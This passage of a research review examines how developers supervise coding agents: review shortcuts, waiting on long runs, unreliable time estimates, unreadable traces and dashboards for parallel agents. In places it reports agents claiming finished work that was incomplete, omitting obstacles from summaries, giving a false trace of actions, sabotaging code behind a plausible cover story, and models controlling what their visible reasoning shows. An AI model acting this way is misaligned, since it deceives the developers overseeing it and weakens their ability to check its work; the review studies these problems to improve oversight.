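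Reviewing an agent's code is harder than reviewing one's own. One participant had to spend a long time understanding the code before making a change as small as a font size. Corrections can also require another review, because an agent may change something else while fixing a problem. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

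To save time, participants in the interviews used four shortcuts:

- They treated the plan as an accurate description of what the agent had done. A sound plan made them more confident in the code.
- They treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Several added that this depended on the quality of the tests.
- They skimmed summaries, file lists and the names of functions for anything odd. One asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change.
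- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One released a feature in Go, a programming language that the participant had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary because agents produce more output than anyone can check. They may be right, but each shortcut can fail without warning. An agent can depart from its plan, and tests can pass while features are missing, as happened with the rebuilt version of *less*. The fourth shortcut is the most worrying, because developers check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. Huang and colleagues similarly observed that nine developers working within their expertise reviewed every change, while three on unfamiliar tasks watched the agent's decisions and the running program but did not necessarily read the code.

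Agents' own reports are a weak substitute for review. In the 2026 survey, 41% of respondents said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Half sometimes accepted code that they only partly understood, to save the time of writing it again. Some respondents (46%) were concerned that they might have to answer for code that they had not fully grasped or that no longer seemed like their own.

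### In, on and out of the loop

If people can't read everything an agent produces, they can try to improve the conditions under which it works. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, uses three terms for where a developer stands:

- A developer *in the loop* inspects and corrects the agent's work piece by piece.
- A developer *on the loop* maintains the specifications, tests and guidance that shape the work, and leaves the agent to produce it.
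- A developer *out of the loop* describes the software they want and leaves everything about how to build it to the agent.

Suppose the payment migration omits the identifier that prevents double charges. A developer in the loop adds the identifier or tells the agent to add it. A developer on the loop writes a test that fails whenever a payment request lacks the identifier, which catches the same mistake in later runs. A developer out of the loop finds out when a customer complains about being charged twice.

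Writers on weapons and vehicles often use "on the loop" to describe a person who watches a machine and can step in. Someone who follows a trace on their phone is on the loop in that older sense but not necessarily in Morris's.

Morris, who works for the software consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends being on the loop, which is roughly how Lopopolo's team at OpenAI works. Morris argues from practice rather than measurement that people who check every line become a bottleneck, while those who ignore how the software works may end up with tangled code that agents are slow to change.

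In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied up to April 2026, ordinary users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. When the agent also made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, twice as many as when the user kept control of execution.

People also seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic's classifier sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

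### The effort of supervising

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half reported both. The most demanding parts of supervision were understanding and reviewing code they had not written (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

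Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were also more likely to say that agents had made their job less satisfying. The correlation was moderate (0.34), and the survey can't show which came first. About a quarter of respondents agreed both that agents made coding more enjoyable and that agents made the work less satisfying. One respondent described a different kind of fatigue after a week spent mostly reviewing and editing.

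Huang and colleagues report more positive answers. Their respondents rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at 5.1 out of 6 on average. The researchers conclude that experienced developers enjoy working with agents as long as they stay in control. The evidence that their enjoyment depends on control is weak, because the study did not compare developers who had more control with developers who had less.

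Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. Developers asked for more reliable work in 66% of the 175 usable answers. In 59%, they asked for at least one of three other things: agents that show what they are doing and why, agents that stay within set limits, and mistakes that are easy to contain or undo. These three requests are close to the abilities that make up actual control. Reliability alone would only partly satisfy many of these developers.

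### How developers differ

Two developers can give the same agent very different amounts of freedom. Wu and colleagues asked respondents to rate the autonomy they allowed in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. For testing, 53% chose a 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. Differences between developers, some of whom gave higher ratings throughout, accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, while average differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%.

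The activity may still matter to individual developers, because the remaining 70.3% includes individual patterns that cancel out in the averages, as well as measurement error. For example, one developer may let an agent write tests freely while supervising every database change, and a colleague may do the reverse. Some of the 27.6% may come from people using the scale differently, such as one person choosing 4 and another choosing 3 for the same level of supervision. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that any single level of supervision would suit most developers.

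### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

People seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's February 2026 figures cover interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Among those with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

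Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible because someone who reviews each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. The 5% figure may therefore understate how often new users intervene.

Anthropic mentions two other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also started everyone on manual approval at the time, so some of the change may come from users finding the setting they already preferred.

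Long-standing users interrupt more often per turn than new users, but they may interrupt less often per action if their turns are longer. In Anthropic's later data, a prompt led to about 5 actions in sessions by novices at the task and about 12 in sessions by experts. If the same figures applied to new and long-standing users, new users would interrupt about once every 100 actions and long-standing users about once every 133. This is only an illustration, because knowing a task well is not the same as having used Claude Code many times.

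The people in the two groups also differ because some users leave. Anyone who reached 750 sessions did so within five months, averaging about five a day, and had evidently found the agent worth using. For example, 100 new users might include 20 who always approve automatically and 80 who never do. If 50 of the 80 give up and everyone else stays, automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of users without anyone changing their behaviour. The large differences that Wu and colleagues found between developers make such an effect more likely. The interruption rate could also rise if people who don't learn to stop a bad run become discouraged and leave.

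Anthropic's later data offer slight evidence of such discouragement. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. But people who abandon a session may still keep using the product. Following the same accounts from their tenth session to their 750th would show how much individuals change.

By contrast, a related measure fell among Anthropic's own staff, whose average number of interventions per Claude Code session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better agents may need less correction, even from users who know when to intervene.

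None of these figures measures whether an interruption came at the right moment or whether the people who interrupted felt in control. They also describe people at a screen, supervising turns that mostly lasted less than a minute. A developer who approves everything in advance and then goes to bed has adopted only half of the experienced users' approach, because nobody is there to interrupt. Automatic approval is now the default, so many new users start with it before they have had hundreds of sessions to learn when to step in.

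## Waiting for an agent to finish

A developer who wants to be able to interrupt an agent when something goes wrong has to stay nearby, and spends most of that time waiting. Nearly all the research on this kind of waiting covers seconds or minutes, so it applies more directly to a quick bug fix than to a payment migration that runs for hours.

### What makes a wait hard to bear

In *The Psychology of Waiting Lines*, Maister (1985) advised managers of restaurants, clinics and airlines to consider how a wait feels as well as how long it lasts. Maister wrote that a wait feels longer when people don't know how long it will be, get no explanation for it, have nothing to do, or are anxious. A patient told that the doctor is running thirty minutes late is annoyed at first and then settles down. If the receptionist says the doctor will be free soon, the patient stays on edge the whole time, "afraid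 to depart and come back".

Someone waiting for a coding agent usually expects to be needed soon but doesn't know when. The agent may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment, and if it asks while the developer is at lunch, the work may stop until they return. Maister thought that waiting without an explanation makes people feel powerless, which is close to what some developers mean when they say they have lost control. He argued from anecdotes and offered his ideas as propositions for others to test, but his examples cover long waits as well as short ones, from ten minutes past an appointment to hours on an aeroplane.

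Myers tested one remedy, a progress indicator such as a bar or dial that fills up as a program works. *Using Percent-Done Progress Indicators to Enhance User Interfaces* (Myers, 1985) summarises the experiment, in which 48 people each used two versions of a simplified transport-management program and rated them on scales such as "anxious" to "relaxed". They rated versions with progress indicators clearly higher. Myers also hoped to confirm earlier findings that people prefer regular delays to irregular ones, but found no significant preference.

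The experiment concerned pauses in an interactive program, but some of Myers's reasons for using progress indicators also apply to longer waits. An indicator shows that the computer has accepted a command and has not crashed, and it lets people estimate when the work will finish so they can plan their time. Planning may matter most in a run of several hours, when a developer might use the estimate to decide whether to stay up for the result.

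Visible effort can also make people happier with a wait without shortening it. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) found that people can prefer a website that makes them wait to one that returns identical results instantly, if the slower site signals that it is working hard. Their five experiments simulated online travel and dating services, which differ greatly from an overnight agent run. Still, a developer watching an agent's commands scroll past might feel reassured for the same reason. That reassurance would not mean the developer had more control, because an agent that keeps retrying a failed repair can look as busy as one making progress.

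### Why an honest progress bar is hard to build

A progress bar needs a total, such as the number of files to copy. A coding agent has no total, because the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. Suppose that by 20:00 the agent has rewritten half of the shop's calls to the old payment library, and a bar shows 50%. A test then shows that the refund records depend on the old library's transaction numbers, so the agent has to change another 40 files, and the bar must stand still or move backwards. When no quantity is known, MIT's *Progress Indicator*, a page of design advice, recommends just showing that the process is still going on.

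A user who asks an agent how long it will take may get a badly wrong estimate. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, explains that a language model has learned from its training data how long tasks take people, but has no direct access to its own speed or to the time that passes while it generates text. Its speed also depends on hardware and network delays that don't appear in the prompt. On six tasks that required tools, such as debugging a project with several files, older models' estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10. Even after finishing tasks that had run for ten minutes, GPT-4o reported that they had taken 30 seconds.

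Newer agents do better, partly because they can check a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to forecast how long they would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed separate runs. The agents were Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median run lasted 13 minutes for Fable, 6 for Sol and 10 for Astra. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 3.8 for Sol and 2.9 for Astra, and most forecasts were too long. Most of the measured runs were far shorter than six hours, but as an illustration, if a six-hour forecast were wrong by a factor of 2.6, the run would last about two hours and twenty minutes or nearly sixteen hours.

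A developer could instead tell the agent how long to work, to make the wait predictable. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this with requested times from about a minute to 60 hours, though only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours. Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, Sol 39% and Fable 4%. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish its work and then slept until the time was up. For nearly two-thirds of the tasks, the score was the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest, which was typically a sixteenth as long.

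Some systems estimate the remaining work instead of asking for a single forecast. *JS$^2$* (2026), which describes a way to serve agents' model requests faster, subtracts the number of steps completed from the number in the agent's plan. When there is no plan, it compares the run with similar past tasks. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a design for carbon-aware scheduling of agents, uses a small language model to divide a task into phases, adds up a cautious estimate for each and revises the total during the run. Developers could see the same kinds of estimate, but a count of planned steps is accurate only while the plan stays the same. If refunds turn out to need three extra steps, an agent that had finished six of nine steps has now finished six of twelve.

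A display can also discourage people by showing slow progress too early. In an experiment with online questionnaires, *The impact of progress indicators on task completion* found that more people gave up when the early feedback indicated slow progress. The participants were filling in the questionnaires themselves, so the result applies only loosely to people waiting for an agent. Still, if an agent spends its first half-hour reading code, a developer might think it is getting nowhere and stop a run that was going well.

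### Too long to watch, too short to leave

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of how people wait for agents. The researchers interviewed 12 people at a large technology company: four software engineers, four people in design roles and four researchers. All of them regularly used agents, including coding agents, research tools and video generators, and their waits lasted from 15 seconds to several minutes. The interviewers asked them to describe their two or three most recent waits instead of a typical one.

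The participants could rarely predict how long a wait would last, so they couldn't tell whether it was worth starting anything else. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Most had tried both staying and leaving.

Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent to catch mistakes. Sometimes this worked, as when one of them saw an agent "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped it. More often, they couldn't follow the trace and felt that they were wasting time. One participant regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

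Eleven people switched to other work while they waited, and seven used their phones or social media. They often spent longer on other tasks than they intended, and had lost their focus when they came back.

Some participants used the time to think about what to ask for next, but had nowhere to develop their ideas. A new chat had no record of what the agent had done so far, and opening one took them away from the run. They wanted help developing their ideas, as long as it stayed in the background. One expected to resent anything that told them what to do, and another said that "not every window of time needs to be filled with a system".

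### Sidecar

Pu and colleagues designed Sidecar, a side chat in the same browser tab as the agent, for these waits. It has access to the conversation, the trace and the code as the agent writes it. Users can ask questions about the run or draft their next instruction, but Sidecar can't change the agent's work.

Below the chat, Sidecar lists decisions the agent made without being asked, such as the formula for how many dishes a shared dinner needs. It also suggests directions to explore, such as tracking the guests' allergies. An earlier design used larger cards that appeared and disappeared during the wait, but these drew too much attention. The final version shows small text that users can ignore.

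To test Sidecar, the researchers recruited 16 people from a large technology company. Each worked on two tasks for about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one with the agent's ordinary interface. Eight built small web applications and the other eight generated videos, so only half used a coding agent. The median wait was 72 seconds with Sidecar and 76 seconds without it.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
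|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the participant left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| "My attention drifted away" (median, 1–7) | 6 | 3 |
| Made progress while the agent worked (median, 1–7) | 2 | 5 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (median, 1–7) | 3.5 | 5 |
| Considered new alternatives (median, 1–7) | 4 | 6 |
| Understood what the AI was doing (median, 1–7) | 4.5 | 5 |
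| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 2.5 | 5 |

All the differences in ratings were statistically significant except the one for understanding, so participants felt more involved in the agent's work but did not clearly feel that they understood it better. The survey had no question about control, but Sidecar gave some participants more actual control. Six discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, and one of them interrupted the run because of what Sidecar showed.

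The higher mental demand came partly from extra thinking about their own task, which participants welcomed, and partly from working out what each suggestion meant and how it related to what the agent was doing. One participant was still following up a suggestion when the next appeared, and described a "loop of thinking ahead". A designer saw notes about an algorithm that she had deliberately left to the agent. Participants also had little time to learn the tool, so the effort might fall with practice. Five of them mentioned the tool's novelty, so their interest might fade as well.

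The ratings of progress need some caution because people can misjudge how much AI tools help them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 developers. The developers estimated that the tools had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with them. Those tools are long out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is a reason not to assume that a sense of progress during a wait is accurate.

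### Watching, switching and starting more agents

Watching the agent takes the most attention but leaves a developer best placed to step in, provided they can follow what they see. Often they can't. In *From Tokens to Structure* (2026), people described generated code that appeared too fast to read, and some let it finish first. A developer in that position has given the wait their full attention and still has to read the result from the beginning.

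Switching tasks while an agent runs frees some attention, but less than one might expect. When someone has good reason to leave a task and returns to it later, the hardest part is usually remembering where they were. Pu and colleagues argue that leaving an agent is different because people keep monitoring it while they do something else. Six of their 16 participants described breaking off a side task to check whether the agent had stalled or needed them. One said, "Your vigilance is everywhere." One person in *From Tokens to Structure* switched tasks during nearly every wait, despite believing it was much better to stay focused on one task.

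A developer who switches to another task also notices mistakes later. If the agent misunderstands the request in its second minute and the developer checks back in the tenth, they must find where it went wrong and undo eight minutes of work.

Developers can make use of the wait by starting more agents, as four of Pu and colleagues' participants described doing, but they then have more runs to monitor. Suppose an agent works for 15 minutes and then needs five minutes of review before its next task. A developer with four such agents has no spare time, because reviewing each of them once takes 20 minutes and by then the first is waiting again. With a fifth, at least one agent is always waiting for the developer. Long before reaching that number, the developer has stopped watching any agent while it works, so they find mistakes only when a run ends.

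Supervising several agents at once is probably harder the more their tasks differ. Two participants sometimes gave several agents the same prompt to get a variety of results, which requires remembering only one request. A developer supervising a payment migration, a home page redesign and a security fix would have to remember three.

### Evenings and weekends

An agent that runs past the end of the workday can also keep the developer working. In LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026), developers described coding late into the night and losing whole weekends to agents. One said he stayed late "because I can't get myself to get up from the computer". The blogger Steve Yegge compared each prompt to pulling the lever of a slot machine, because the rewards are unpredictable and occasionally large.

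LeadDev also cites a study by the analytics firm Multitudes, which tracked more than 500 developers and found a 19.6% rise in out-of-hours commits among those using AI tools. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code. An agent can make one while its user is asleep, so some of the rise may reflect unattended runs. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, observing a technology company saw people send a prompt just before leaving their desks so that an agent could work while they were away, which left fewer pauses in the workday.

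Davis, Amusuo and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case in *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment*. One of them, a professor of software engineering, spent 12 weeks building a system with coding agents and read almost none of the code. Their ethics statement reports that "obsessive tool use" led him to neglect personal relationships and that long sessions caused physical strain. This is a single case, and he began the project under a legal deadline, so the agents may not have been the only reason for the long hours.

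These accounts are good evidence that some people find it hard to stop working with agents. They are much weaker evidence about people who check a run from bed, because none includes a count of how often anyone did so. The motives may also differ. The developers in LeadDev's account mostly sounded excited about what they could build, whereas someone who opens their phone at 22:00 to look at the payment migration may be worried about it.

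### When the wait lasts for hours

A six-hour wait could be easier than a six-minute one, because nobody expects the developer to sit through it. They can have dinner, go to bed, and decide not to look until nine the next morning, which gives their wait a known end even though the agent's finishing time is unknown. Maister observed that people who arrive half an hour early for an appointment wait contentedly until the scheduled time and get irritated only after it passes. A developer with a fixed time to look may be similarly content, even if the agent finishes nine hours earlier, at midnight.

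This works only if the agent doesn't stop early with a question. A developer who knows it might stop may check repeatedly during the evening, and the divided attention that Pu and colleagues observed over a minute or so would then last until bedtime. A notification whenever the agent stops might prevent this, if the developer trusts it to arrive. No participant in the Sidecar study waited for hours, so the idea that developers relax once they can leave is still a guess.

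Returning to the work may be harder after a long wait. Maister noticed that airline passengers who sat patiently for hours become furious over a few extra minutes at the gate, and suggested that waits feel longest once the service is over. At nine in the morning, the agent has finished, but the shop can't use the new code until somebody reviews it. The review is useful, unlike standing in the aisle of an aeroplane, but a developer who feels that the job is already done may hurry through it.

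A later paper with the same title, Norman's *The Psychology of Waiting Lines*, proposes that the memory of an event matters more than the experience. A developer who slept through the migration remembers only the request they typed and the result they found. They still have to find out whether the agent finished or just stopped, which decisions it made at 21:00 and why, and whether its summary matches the 140 changed files. Not having followed the work also makes it harder for them to take over if something is wrong.

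## Seeing what an agent is doing

At nine in the morning, the developer has a diff of 140 files, a saved trace and the agent's closing summary from the overnight payment migration, but may still be unable to work out what happened. The record may leave out part of what the agent produced, be too long to read, or be wrong because the agent misdescribed what it did. These problems need different remedies. A shorter summary is easier to read, but it leaves more out and doesn't correct an inaccurate account.

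### Reasoning that developers cannot read

The largest gap in the record is the model's reasoning, the text many models produce to work through a problem before they write a command or a message. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), which compares how coding agents behave in different programming languages, notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic models it used do not show this text to users, even though users pay for it.

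Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, found the same gap in saved logs. They collected about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from the everyday work of 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. The original logs contain the developers' requests, the agents' messages, and every tool call and its result in plain text, but the reasoning only in encrypted form. Codex counts its reasoning separately, and it came to 36.8 million of the 90.1 million tokens that the models produced, or 41%. (A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.)

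The trace of the migration therefore records what the agent did at 21:00 but may not record why. If the agent decided to treat a timed-out payment as failed, the developer can find the edit and the files the agent read just before it. But they have to infer the reason or ask the agent, which may by now be working from a compacted summary.

### How long a six-hour trace takes to read

Even the readable part of a trace is far longer than most people would read. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median writing speed was 46.8 tokens per second for Claude models and 33.9 for Codex. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute, or about 5.3 tokens per second. While writing, the agents therefore produced text six to nine times as fast as people read.

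Tools such as test suites took up about 60% of the time that agents spent on requests, so the models were writing for only part of it. Overall, they produced 186.9 million tokens in 2,783 hours, or about 67,000 an hour. At that rate, a six-hour run would produce about 400,000 tokens, or 300,000 words, which would take 21 hours to read. If hidden reasoning made up the same share of both agents' output as it did of Codex's, the readable part would still take more than 12 hours.

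This estimate leaves out command output and the contents of files the agent opened, which would at least double the text. People probably also read code more slowly than prose. On the other hand, the average request in these logs took only 4.3 minutes, and a six-hour run may spend a larger share of its time waiting. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of the time spent on tools, so a migration that keeps running a slow test suite would produce less text per hour. Even with a third as much text, reading would take seven hours, longer than the run itself.

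The diff is shorter but still long. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) quotes a blogger's estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code per minute, while agents write 140 to 200. At that reading speed, the 13,000 lines of Checkly's overnight rewrite would take about 5.5 to 11 hours to read.

People stop reading long before they face that much text. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four software engineers as each asked the coding agent Cline for a script that copies data between Excel files. Most of them read the plan carefully. Two looked away while the agent worked, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards, without access to the code, none of them could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first one did. They had mainly checked whether the Excel file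 looked right.

We can't tell how common this is from four people doing one small task, and an engineer has little reason to count the functions in a simple script. But the participants' attention faded within one short task, so even a short trace can go unread.

### Displays that help people find mistakes

Designers have tried to replace the full trace with something shorter. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several designs in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browsed the web to answer questions and run errands, but its trace had a similar structure to a coding agent's. It included a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

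In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and used the ordinary trace to check its work. The agent successfully added a pizza to an online order in eight of nine attempts, but ten of its 12 answers were wrong when it had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Its most common mistake was estimating a child's ticket price when it could not find one. It did this six times, and only three participants noticed. Participants also found the trace wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing something.

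For the second study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand and asked participants whether the agent's finished answers were correct:

- The *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The *Citation* design explained the answer in a short text, with links from phrases to the relevant screenshots.
- The *Specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions that the agent had made.

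| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgements of all answers | 57% | 63% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

Each design was tested on its own three tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the tasks were. Participants' comments suggest another reason for the Flowchart's poor result. Several accepted wrong answers because the sequence of steps looked sensible, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out one step badly. A flowchart of the payment migration would show the agent finding the old calls, rewriting them and running the tests, and it would look the same whether or not the new calls included the identifier that prevents double charges.

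In the third study, the researchers added the Specification to the full trace, so participants could click a requirement to go straight to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two answers out of 48. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary trace, though with so few people this difference could be chance.

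The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display's only improvement to their accuracy was that they rejected two fewer correct answers. But they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this confidence. A requirement received a tick whenever the agent's trace described it as met, even if it was not. A display built on the agent's account repeats the mistakes in that account. In software, a better basis for a tick would be a test that checks the requirement directly, although a developer would still need to know that the test was a good one.

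The list of assumptions seems more promising. Participants praised it, and in the second study two of them used it to find errors. For the migration, the list might include "a timed-out payment counts as failed". A developer who knows the shop can judge that statement without reading any code. Someone or something still has to identify the agent's assumptions, and in these studies the researchers did that by hand.

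A graph of a coding agent's trace produced better results in a different kind of test. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws each action as a node and connects the nodes with arrows. Larger nodes are actions that took longer, and failed actions appear in red. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about excerpts from ten real coding sessions, half of them shown as graphs and half as ordinary text logs. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with the graph and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

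One person who later used VibeTrace for their own work had asked an agent to compare two interface techniques and present the findings as a web page. The graph showed three red nodes. The first was a rejected web search, which did no harm because later searches worked. The other two showed that the agent had not produced the web page because it lacked the tool it needed to write files.

The 20 participants had to say what an agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to decide whether the result was right, which is harder because a wrong result may involve no failed action. VibeTrace would help a developer find where the migration's tests started failing. But if the agent left out the payment identifier and every command succeeded, the graph would have no red node marking the omission.

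### What a diff leaves out

A diff omits the options the agent rejected, the tests that failed along the way and the reasons for each change. It also doesn't show where the agent decided to leave code unchanged. If the agent read the refund code and wrongly concluded that it could stay as it was, the diff contains nothing about refunds for a reviewer to question.

*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) gives an example of the problem in a web application where all database access must go through one dedicated part of the program. A user asks an agent to make the product catalogue faster by keeping copies of frequently used data. The agent does so, but breaks the rule by fetching the data straight from the database. The application gets faster and the tests pass. The diff shows an ordinary-looking database query, so a reviewer who doesn't know or remember the rule has no reason to object.

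The paper proposes adding three things to the diff:

1. A person writes down the design rules in a form that software can check, such as "all database access goes through this module".
2. The software around the agent records its tool calls, plans and stated reasons as it works. In the example, the record includes the agent's reason for the shortcut, which was to reduce delay.
3. A program turns that record into a graph of reasons and actions, and flags any step whose stated intention conflicts with a rule.

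A reviewer would read the graph alongside the diff and should be able to reconstruct the main steps without help. If reviewers often couldn't, the team would treat that as a sign that people were losing their understanding of the system.

Nobody has tested whether this works. *Beyond the 'Diff'* describes a technical design but reports no results from using it, and leaves studies with reviewers for later. The closest evidence comes from the trace displays above. A graph made traces easier to follow, but seeing a sensible-looking process also led people to accept wrong answers.

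In the paper's own example, the written rule may help more than a record of the agent's reasons, because an automatic check could find a database query in the wrong part of the program without that record. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI already uses custom checks on the structure of its code. The record would matter more for decisions that no rule covers, such as how to treat a timed-out payment. It would also help a reviewer decide whether the agent had misunderstood the rule or knowingly ignored it, but only if people could read and believe the reasons it contained.

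### The agent's own account

A monitor can't display reasoning that the model never wrote. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says other oversight methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. In a graph like the one in *Beyond the 'Diff'*, more steps may therefore appear without a reason, or with a reason that played little part in the decision.

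Closing reports can also omit what a developer most needs to know. In OpenAI's tests, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment measures, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI has added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. If the agent in the migration couldn't find the file that describes the shop's refund rules, the developer would want the summary to mention that first.

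Sometimes a report is false. In the pizza task, the agent had added three items to the order according to the trace, but the browser showed two. The participant believed the trace.

Before building VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who questioned the reliability of summaries written by agents and preferred a record of observable actions and their results. A harness can provide much of that record without relying on the model's description. For example, the log entry for a test command contains the output of the tests, whatever the agent later writes about them.

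People don't always check, though. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their code. The most common reason was that they had barely reviewed it (67%), followed by a plausible cover story from the agent (22%). Developers don't normally have to worry about deliberate sabotage, but they could miss an ordinary mistake in the same way if the agent explained it confidently.

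### Several agents on one dashboard

All these difficulties grow when a developer supervises several agents at once, as some do to fill the time they would otherwise spend waiting. In June 2026, Long and others at Microsoft Research interviewed 14 colleagues who had done this. On average, they estimated spending 45% of their coding time running several agent sessions in parallel and 49% running one. Eight of them usually had three sessions open.

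All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took extra work. One, returning to a session, "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot". Most arranged their screens to see every session at a glance, and some watched for a spinning icon to stop. They most often missed questions and errors, the two signals that needed an immediate response, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

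Long and colleagues designed ParallelPilot to take over some of this work. It has three parts:

- A planning page divides tasks among agents. It points out when two tasks would change the same file or when one depends on another.
- A logger saves each session and writes a longer summary for catching up and a shorter one for checking progress.
- A dashboard shows a card for each task. The card blinks when the agent asks a question, runs into an error or has been inactive for a long time. When an agent reports that it has finished, the developer has to confirm this before the card moves to "Done".

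Developers still read the details and answer questions in the agents' own windows.

In August 2026, 16 developers from one company tried ParallelPilot. All but one described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each had up to 20 minutes to complete six small tasks with ParallelPilot and up to 20 minutes for six without it, using GitHub Copilot both times. The tasks involved two simple apps, one for dating and one for shopping, and the researchers varied which app and which condition came first.

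| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed attention (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress (1–7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Tracking the agents took mental effort (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
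| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and participants were much more aware of what was going on while putting in less effort. Their sense of control, success in redirecting agents, confidence when they intervened, and trust in the agents' output hardly changed, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Nine of the 16 participants saw no difference between the setups in how easy it was to verify the work.

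Long and colleagues draw two explanations from the interviews. First, the dashboard helped people see when an agent needed them, but not what to do about it. A blinking card leads a developer to a stalled agent. But to correct the agent, the developer has to know what it has tried and whether its approach makes sense, which a one-line summary doesn't include. The card also doesn't blink if an agent is still running but doing the wrong thing. Second, the display seemed to encourage people to keep the work moving. One participant noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" and asked fewer follow-up questions.

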